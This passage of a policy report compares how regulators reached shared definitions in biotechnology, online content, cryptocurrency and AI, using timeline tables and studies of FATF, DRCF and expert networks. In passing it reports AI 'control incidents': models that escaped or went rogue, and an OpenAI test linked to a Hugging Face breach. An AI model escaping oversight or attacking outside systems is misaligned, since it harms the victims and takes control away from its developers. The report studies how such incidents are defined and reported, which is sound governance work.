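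The agencies advise developers to coordinate with affected parties and to give outsiders a way to report problems. For the victim, the attack is also an ordinary cybersecurity incident, to which existing laws and procedures apply. This division of labour is reasonable, but coordination is only a recommendation, and a company with a thousand confusing alerts may not know whom to call. OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own test. The Paris signatories went a little further in principle by recognising that legal frameworks should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

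Other critics doubt that voluntary reporting can work, because it fails when a company doesn't notice an escape or notices one and keeps quiet. Outside researchers found the German wiki, and according to The Next Web, Reuters had established that OpenAI's leadership knew about it weeks before saying anything. KQED asked how often models had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it, and nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer.

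There are two decent arguments for a voluntary text. The agencies expect technical solutions to keep changing, and they can revise guidance in weeks, while a statute takes years. Legislators can also copy a definition into law once people have tried it out. But SB 53 is compulsory, and it produced no report either, because of its threshold. Without both a good definition and a compulsory duty to report, the state learns about escapes from the newspapers. Combining the agencies' definition with SB 53's duty looks like the obvious next step, although California would first need a severity scale so that its office could handle the volume of reports.

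Companies' lawyers will care most about the objection that a candid report can become evidence. After OpenAI described the breach, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that a subpoena followed around the beginning of October, as a federal inquiry into OpenAI and other developers also appeared to be widening. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given what he considers OpenAI's poor security practices. The European requests for information also followed voluntary disclosures. A lawyer at another company could fairly conclude that companies that disclose incidents get sued.

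Regulators have offered some protection to companies that report incidents. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold in practice. In California, companies' incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may receive them with trade secrets removed. Neither protection stops a regulator from using what it learns. Confidentiality also keeps other developers from learning from the reports. California's Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first summary of incidents until 2027.

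The legal worry about disclosure is real, but the Hugging Face case is weak evidence for it. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI said anything, so silence would not have kept the attack secret and would have made OpenAI look much worse once someone traced it. California is suing over the security practices behind the breach, which it could have investigated without OpenAI's disclosure. Disclosure is harder to encourage when little or no harm reaches anyone outside the company and the company can plausibly hope nobody will find out, and incidents like the German wiki are closer to that situation. The October definition covers such incidents but most reporting laws do not, so companies have the least to gain from disclosing them.

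## Which institutional arrangements shortened the time

Three US agencies defined an AI control incident within three months of the Hugging Face breach. Two others took nearly twelve years to publish a shared view of which crypto tokens were securities. The table lists the dates of all seventeen definitions in the five cases, with months since the first alarm in brackets.

| Definition | First alarm | First common text | First common use | Months from text to use |
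|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory hazards of recombinant DNA, US | June 1973 | January 1977 (43) | 1977 | Under 12 |
| Release of engineered organisms, between countries | June 1976 | Summer 1986 (about 120) | None by 1990 | – |
| Child abuse images, Britain | July 1995 | September 1996 (14) | December 1996 (16) | 2 |
| Child abuse images, between countries | July 1995 | November 2001 (76) | July 2004 (107) | 31 |
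| Racist material, between countries, without the US | January 1996 | January 2003 (84) | March 2006 (121) | 37 |
| Lawful but harmful content | February 1995 | None | None | – |
| Synthetic biology's harm to biodiversity | October 2010 | None | None | – |
| Misuse of made-to-order DNA, US | Mid-2004 | October 2010 (about 76) | Due October 2027 | – |
| Money laundering through cryptocurrency | March 2013 | June 2015 (27) | 2020 (about 84) | About 57 |
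| Crypto investor protection, US | May 2014 | March 2026 (142) | Unclear | – |
| Crypto investor protection, EU | December 2013 | May 2023 (113) | June 2024 (126) | 13 |
| AI system | May 2016 | May 2019 (36) | February 2025 (105) | 69 |
| AI discrimination, EU | May 2016 | June 2024 (97) | February 2025 (105) | 8 |
| Catastrophic AI misuse and loss of control | May 2023 | November 2023 (6) | None | – |
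| AI incident | July 2022 | May 2024 (22) | None | – |
| AI control incident, US | July 2026 | October 2026 (3) | None | – |
| AI control incident, between countries | July 2026 | None | None | – |

Regulators had produced fourteen common texts by December 2026, at a median of about 60 months after the alarm. They had clearly applied eight of them to real cases, at a median of 105 months. Both medians understate how long regulators take, because they leave out unfinished definitions.

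Writing a text quickly did not reliably lead to its quick use. Regulators wrote five of the texts in under 30 months but have applied only two, on abuse images in Britain and on money laundering. The other three concern AI, and the oldest dates from November 2023. The Budapest Convention took 31 months to go from text to use, so it is too early to call the AI texts failures.

### Seven arrangements

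Seven arrangements may have shortened the time to a shared definition. Deciding which definitions had each arrangement takes judgement. The last column gives a case that went against expectation.

| Arrangement | Had it | Lacked it | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing offence or legal category supplies the definition | Abuse images; money laundering; made-to-order DNA | Lawful but harmful content; synthetic biology | US crypto investor protection: the *Howey* test dates from 1946, but agreement took 142 months |
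| One body has a mandate to write it | Laboratory hazards; money laundering; AI system; AI incident | Lawful but harmful content; US crypto investor protection | Synthetic biology: experts received a mandate in 2014, but the parties did not adopt their text |
| A working definition has a revision date | Laboratory hazards, loosely | Nearly all the others | AI system: no fixed date, but the OECD revised it in 2023 |
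| Peer review with penalties | Money laundering | All the others | Vietnam: on the grey list since 2023, but no licensing law in force by mid-2026 |
| A shared flow of reported cases | Abuse images | Synthetic biology; AI control incidents | US crypto investor protection: judges and agencies saw the same sales and disagreed |
| An industry-run intermediary with public backing | Abuse images in Britain; made-to-order DNA | Money laundering; AI | Web-page ratings: the European Commission encouraged them, but few publishers used them |
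| A fixed deadline | Money laundering | Laboratory hazards; lawful but harmful content | Made-to-order DNA: a 90-day deadline in 2025 led to a new policy after eighteen months |

### Old categories and narrow questions

Existing laws helped most when they already specified who had to act and how serious a case had to be. Under Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978, a single indecent photograph of a child was enough for an offence, and American money transmitters already had to register and keep records. The *Howey* test for securities was less helpful because it depends on how a seller persuaded a buyer, so regulators had to decide again whether each new kind of sale involved a security. That decision also determined which agency would be in charge.

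Discrimination by AI is a similar exception. Governments had banned discrimination in hiring and lending for decades before the White House warned in 2016 that software could discriminate. Those laws gave officials a word for the harm, but no settled way to detect it in a program or to divide the blame between the developer and the employer.

A narrow question can help governments agree on a definition, much as an old offence can. Zarate and Watson (2022), in *Lexicon of Terror*, argue that governments have widely adopted a definition of terrorism, although the term is usually cited as one they cannot define because people disagree about who is a terrorist and who is a freedom fighter. They cite a United Nations treaty against financing terrorism, which contains a basic definition and has 189 countries as parties, and related commitments that more than 200 jurisdictions have made through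 FATF. If they are right, governments made more progress by asking what people may not finance than by trying to define terrorism in general.

### Who writes the text and who can refuse it

Definitions were usually written faster when one body had the job of writing them. The OECD's two definitions and FATF's guidance each took three years or less. The Convention on Biological Diversity also gave its experts a clear mandate, but its parties declined to adopt the result. The parties normally decide by consensus, so a few governments could hold up the text, whereas FATF has about forty members and NIH could issue its guidelines alone. The number of people who can refuse a text probably affects the speed more than who drafts it.

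Experts can still make refusal less likely. Haas (1992) gives the standard explanation in *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on international negotiations. Haas calls a network of recognised specialists an "epistemic community" if its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Officials who face a technical problem they don't understand turn to these networks for advice. If officials in several countries consult the same network, they hear the same account of the problem, and their policies tend to converge.

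The collection covers five of these networks and two similar groups, in fields that include nuclear arms control, whaling, food aid and the ozone layer. The contributors describe what the experts believed and did. They then compare officials in one country over time, and countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. Haas had already found the effect in *Do regimes matter?* (1989), a study of pollution control in the Mediterranean. An international plan there gave a group of experts influence over their own governments, which then developed similar policies.

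Haas accepts that his theory of epistemic communities has limits. One contributor, G. John Ikenberry, studied the economists behind the economic settlement after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only in areas away from political struggle. Haas also concludes that the distribution of power between states strongly limits what any network can achieve. Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities*, adds that these networks differ in influence, so it is not enough to ask whether one exists.

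The biologists at Asilomar fit Haas's description closely because they had similar training, saw the hazard the same way and wanted to resume their experiments. The United Nations' AI panel fits it less well because its members include scientists from rival powers and a journalist. This breadth makes the panel more representative but, on Haas's account, less likely to give governments a single definition.

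Another way to win agreement is to promise that the text is temporary, as Asilomar's scientists and FATF both did. But nobody in the five cases set a revision date and kept to it. NIH promised annual reviews but took thirty months to finish the first, and US health officials replaced their 2010 guidance on DNA orders after thirteen years. The periodic review that the GW Regulatory Studies Center recommends is therefore almost untested in these cases.

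Formal rules are harder still to revise. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) cites a US Government Accountability Office review of sixteen rules that took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. An agency that had to repeat that process to change a threshold would often leave it unchanged.

### Whether the grey list works

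Only FATF combined peer review with a penalty. But it published both its guidance and its binding definition before it first rated countries on them, so the threat of a bad rating under the new text cannot explain how quickly it wrote them. Peer review could only have affected what governments did with the text afterwards.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that the Financial Action Task Force's lists work through banks. Banks see a listed country as risky and move money elsewhere, and the government changes its laws to get the money back. Morse found that banks did respond to listing this way, and that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism.

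In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) doubted that listing a country moves money, and in a fuller version published in 2024 they reran Morse's calculation. Gaps in the data had limited Morse's sample to ten countries and 656 quarterly observations, in which listing was associated with a 14 per cent fall in cross-border bank liabilities. When they dropped the variables with gaps, the sample grew to 47 listed countries and 88 that FATF had never listed, and the fall shrank to about 2 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. They think one reason is that banks already check customers against many competing lists and buy detailed profiles from screening companies, so FATF's lists add little. On this view, governments comply because they expect a financial punishment that mostly doesn't happen.

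The most recent estimates are closer to Morse's. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimated the effect of listing in two ways. First, they compared flows in the quarters around a listing with the flows they would otherwise have expected, using machine learning to choose which economic conditions to control for. Second, they looked for a sudden jump when the list was published. They found that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and that countries regained only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list. The effect on outflows was smaller and less certain. An earlier study they cite found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments through the SWIFT network but did not consistently send fewer.

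These results may conflict less than they seem to, because Lagarda and Verastegui found the largest falls in inflows in developing countries and in economies open to trade, and an average across many kinds of country could hide those falls. But the two researchers stress that they measured the movement of money, not whether countries had less money laundering.

Governments' belief that they will be punished matters more for reaching a shared definition than whether the punishment is real. FATF's pressure probably helped spread the text. But far more governments have passed a Travel Rule law than have acted to supervise compliance, as one might expect if some were mainly trying to stay off a FATF list.

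### Reported cases, industry bodies and deadlines

A flow of cases helped regulators apply a definition more than it helped them write one. Britain's hotline for abuse images opened after the R3 agreement, so its reports cannot have sped up the negotiations, but they gave staff a steady supply of decisions to make using the same criteria. In the United States, judges and agencies considered a long series of token sales and still disagreed about sales on exchanges.

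Regulators can collect cases before any harm occurs. Alexanian and colleagues compared DNA screening tools on the same sequences, which turned a general argument about dangerous genes into a list of specific disagreements. AI regulators could do the same by giving officials in several countries the same descriptions of agent behaviour and asking which ones they would want a company to report. This would require few resources and might show that the officials disagree about less than one would expect from their laws.

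Industry bodies succeeded under fairly unusual conditions. The Internet Watch Foundation and the gene synthesis companies each had an existing list or offence to apply, and they faced the threat of prosecution and clumsy legislation respectively. In both cases, a few firms could settle most of the matter between them. Web-page ratings had none of these advantages, since millions of publishers would have had to label their own pages, with no penalty for ignoring the scheme.

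A deadline seems to help only if most of the text already exists. FATF had its own vocabulary and guidance to build on when the G20 set it a deadline in 2018. The officials given 90 days to replace the DNA screening framework still lacked its technical specifications, and the ministers in Seoul had no common AI thresholds to start from.

### Forums for agencies that share a field

Many agencies share a field without any of these arrangements. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, an article about how US agencies make policy together, cites a finding that the average law gives powers to almost three executive agencies. It adds that agencies start most joint policymaking without an instruction from Congress or the president.

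In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) quote President Obama's complaint that one department looked after salmon in fresh water and another in salt water. They doubt that merging agencies would solve the problem, and describe three other kinds of tool: consultation, formal agreements, and joint policymaking. American regulators have used all three in the five cases. The committee that followed President Ford's 1976 memorandum was a form of consultation, the SEC and CFTC signed an agreement in March 2026, and three agencies wrote the AI control incident definition together.

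Freeman and Rossi argue that coordination often has substantial benefits, but they assess the tools for it mainly by legal reasoning and do not compare how long each one takes. The tools can also be given too much credit. The SEC and the CFTC, for example, issued their common text six days after signing their agreement, so the change of leadership in 2025 probably did more to bring them together than the agreement did.

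Some countries have gone further and set up standing forums. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) began as a voluntary body in July 2020, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It brings together the FCA and the regulators for competition, privacy and communications. Its most useful test was the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot that opened in April 2024 and gave companies free informal advice on products that fell under at least two of the four regulators.

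DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), which draws on an independent evaluation, reports 30 applications in a year, of which nine received a full answer and eleven received some help. Answers took between 93 and 169 days, up to three times the eight-week target. One reason was that every regulator involved had to approve each answer, and they had different procedures and different views of how much legal risk to accept. Some regulators had not finished their own policies, and some companies struggled to say what they wanted to know. The evaluators found that the regulators had gained confidence in one another and that companies understood their obligations better, but that the regulators still had not managed to give fully unified answers.

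Like the biodiversity convention, the forum needed all its members to agree, but it had only four. It also worked on one product at a time. Its answers took a few months, which is short compared with the intervals in the first table, but they were not binding, so they fall short of common use.

Other evidence for such forums is thin. DRCF's *Delivering impact through cooperation* (2024) lists savings from shared research and a joint paper by the privacy and competition regulators on website designs that steer people into harmful choices. It relies on a survey of the regulators' staff and comments from outsiders. Cramer's *Collaborative Oversight* compared forums in Britain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Australia and Canada and found that none had yet produced a joint regulation. Australia's regulators formed theirs in 2022 but did not sign a memorandum to formalise it until June 2026, according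 to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital platform regulators forum's adopted memorandum of understanding* (2026). Forums are cheap and probably make later agreement easier, but nobody has shown that they shorten the time to a common definition.

### Harms, crises and powerful states

This account may give institutions too much credit, because some harms are easier to define than others. Comparing the pairs of harms within each technology supports this view. The same British officials and companies agreed on abuse images in weeks, yet never agreed on a definition of lawful but harmful content.

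Other comparisons involve roughly the same harm but different institutions. A definition of abuse images took 16 months to reach common use within Britain and 107 months between countries. The parties to the biodiversity convention never defined synthetic biology, but they agreed on conditions for releasing gene drives, a narrower question that raises much the same concern. The kind of harm probably explains more of the difference in time than any of the seven arrangements, but the arrangements still matter when the harm is similar.

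The speed of the technology explains less than one might expect. Three of the five quickest texts concern AI, which has changed very quickly, although OECD's *Regulating for the future* argues that a shared understanding of a problem is harder to build when a technology develops faster. The same chapter reports that fourteen proposals for AI rules converge on promoting economic benefits while managing public safety and ethical concerns, but agreement this general is easy to reach because it leaves out the thresholds.

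Rabitz (2025) argues in *A theory of international technology regulation* that timing explains much of the pattern between countries, an argument that applies the Collingridge dilemma to treaties. While a technology is new, governments do not know its risks, and a few countries have most of the expertise. Those countries want few limits, while the others want protection or a share of the benefits, so they agree only on declarations and guidelines. Binding rules become possible as the technology spreads and its effects become clearer. But by then companies, ministries and the earlier guidelines have adapted to one another, so governments mostly turn the existing guidelines into law with few changes.

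Rabitz illustrates the theory with a young technology, synthetic biology, and an old one, nuclear power. The money-laundering standard also fits, since FATF moved from a vocabulary to guidance to a binding text while keeping its focus on intermediaries. But two illustrations cannot test a theory. Rabitz has to argue that governments could have agreed on something better, and nobody can observe what they would have done.

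Nuclear power also shows the effect of a crisis. Within a year of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted two treaties, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping them respond. They adopted a convention on nuclear safety only in 1994. The Hugging Face breach had a similar but smaller effect, with US agencies quickly agreeing on what to call such an event but not on how serious it had to be. The collapse of FTX did less, as the SEC and the CFTC published their common text 40 months later. NIH's guidelines did not follow an accident.

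One powerful state may also decide the matter. The United States and other rich countries give FATF's lists much of their force, and American research money will probably spread DNA screening abroad. But the United States has also narrowed texts or kept them weak. It stayed out of the protocol on racist material, and Rabitz finds that it has resisted international rules on synthetic biology that would burden its industry. Power seems to explain who uses a text better than it explains how soon the text appears.

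The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Most of them contain one quick definition and one slow one, so some contrast was certain. Anyone who sorts them by arrangement also knows in advance which were fast. The arrangements also occurred together. Money laundering had four of the seven and abuse images in Britain had three, so neither case can show which arrangement mattered. A better test would start with a list of technologies chosen without regard to how their regulation turned out, including some that never caused alarm.

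### What speed costs

Regulators often saved time by leaving things out. Asilomar's organisers set aside biological weapons, NIH banned the release of engineered organisms instead of setting conditions for it, and FATF left out consumer protection. Each narrow text was a sensible start, but once officials had it, they had less reason to return to what it left out.

Definitions reached quickly can also outlast the technology they describe, as with the limit of 200 base pairs for DNA screening. Rabitz's theory gives a reason to expect this, because people build later rules on early ones. The OECD avoided the problem with its definition of an AI system partly by changing a few phrases before most governments had written the definition into law.

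The other drawback affects those who had no part in the drafting, such as the poorer countries that must follow FATF's standard. Dickinson's complaint about soft law applies here.

A slower procedure would not necessarily be fairer. Cohen and colleagues argue that well-funded companies use public comment periods to organise resistance and prepare lawsuits, and that regulators give industry comments disproportionate attention. Years of consultation may mostly add objections from those who can afford to make them. Including the people affected before drafting begins, as Britain did with laboratory workers' unions, probably matters more than the length of the procedure.

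### When to let agencies disagree

One can reasonably argue against hurrying. Freeman and Rossi think that agencies with overlapping powers can compete and hold one another to account, and that good coordination should preserve these benefits. Biber (2012), replying to them, treats the choice between combining and splitting decisions as one governments will always have to make.

Different rules also let regulators learn from one another. The two FTX subsidiaries that stayed solvent were good evidence for the rules that kept their customers' money separate. Regulators could not have made this comparison if they had all agreed on a weaker approach in 2018. Similarly, California and the EU set very different thresholds for reporting an AI incident, and a few years of experience should show which one produces useful reports.

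Disagreement over definitions does more harm when one body has to pass a case to another. A hotline in Britain needs its Dutch counterpart to recognise the same picture as illegal, and a cryptocurrency exchange that sends a customer's details needs the receiving exchange to accept them. Disagreement here leaves gaps that criminals can use. American agencies labelled bitcoin differently, but this did little harm because each agency decided its own cases.

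Regulators who cannot agree on a threshold can still agree on what to record. The OECD's incident form takes this approach. In the invented city, both agencies could record whether a scooter was hired, what caused the injury and whether the patient stayed overnight. Either agency could then work out the other's figure from the same 880 patients, and after a year or two they could choose a threshold by looking at what each agency's count missed. California and the EU could do the same for AI agents that escape, if companies also kept records of the escapes they don't currently have to report.
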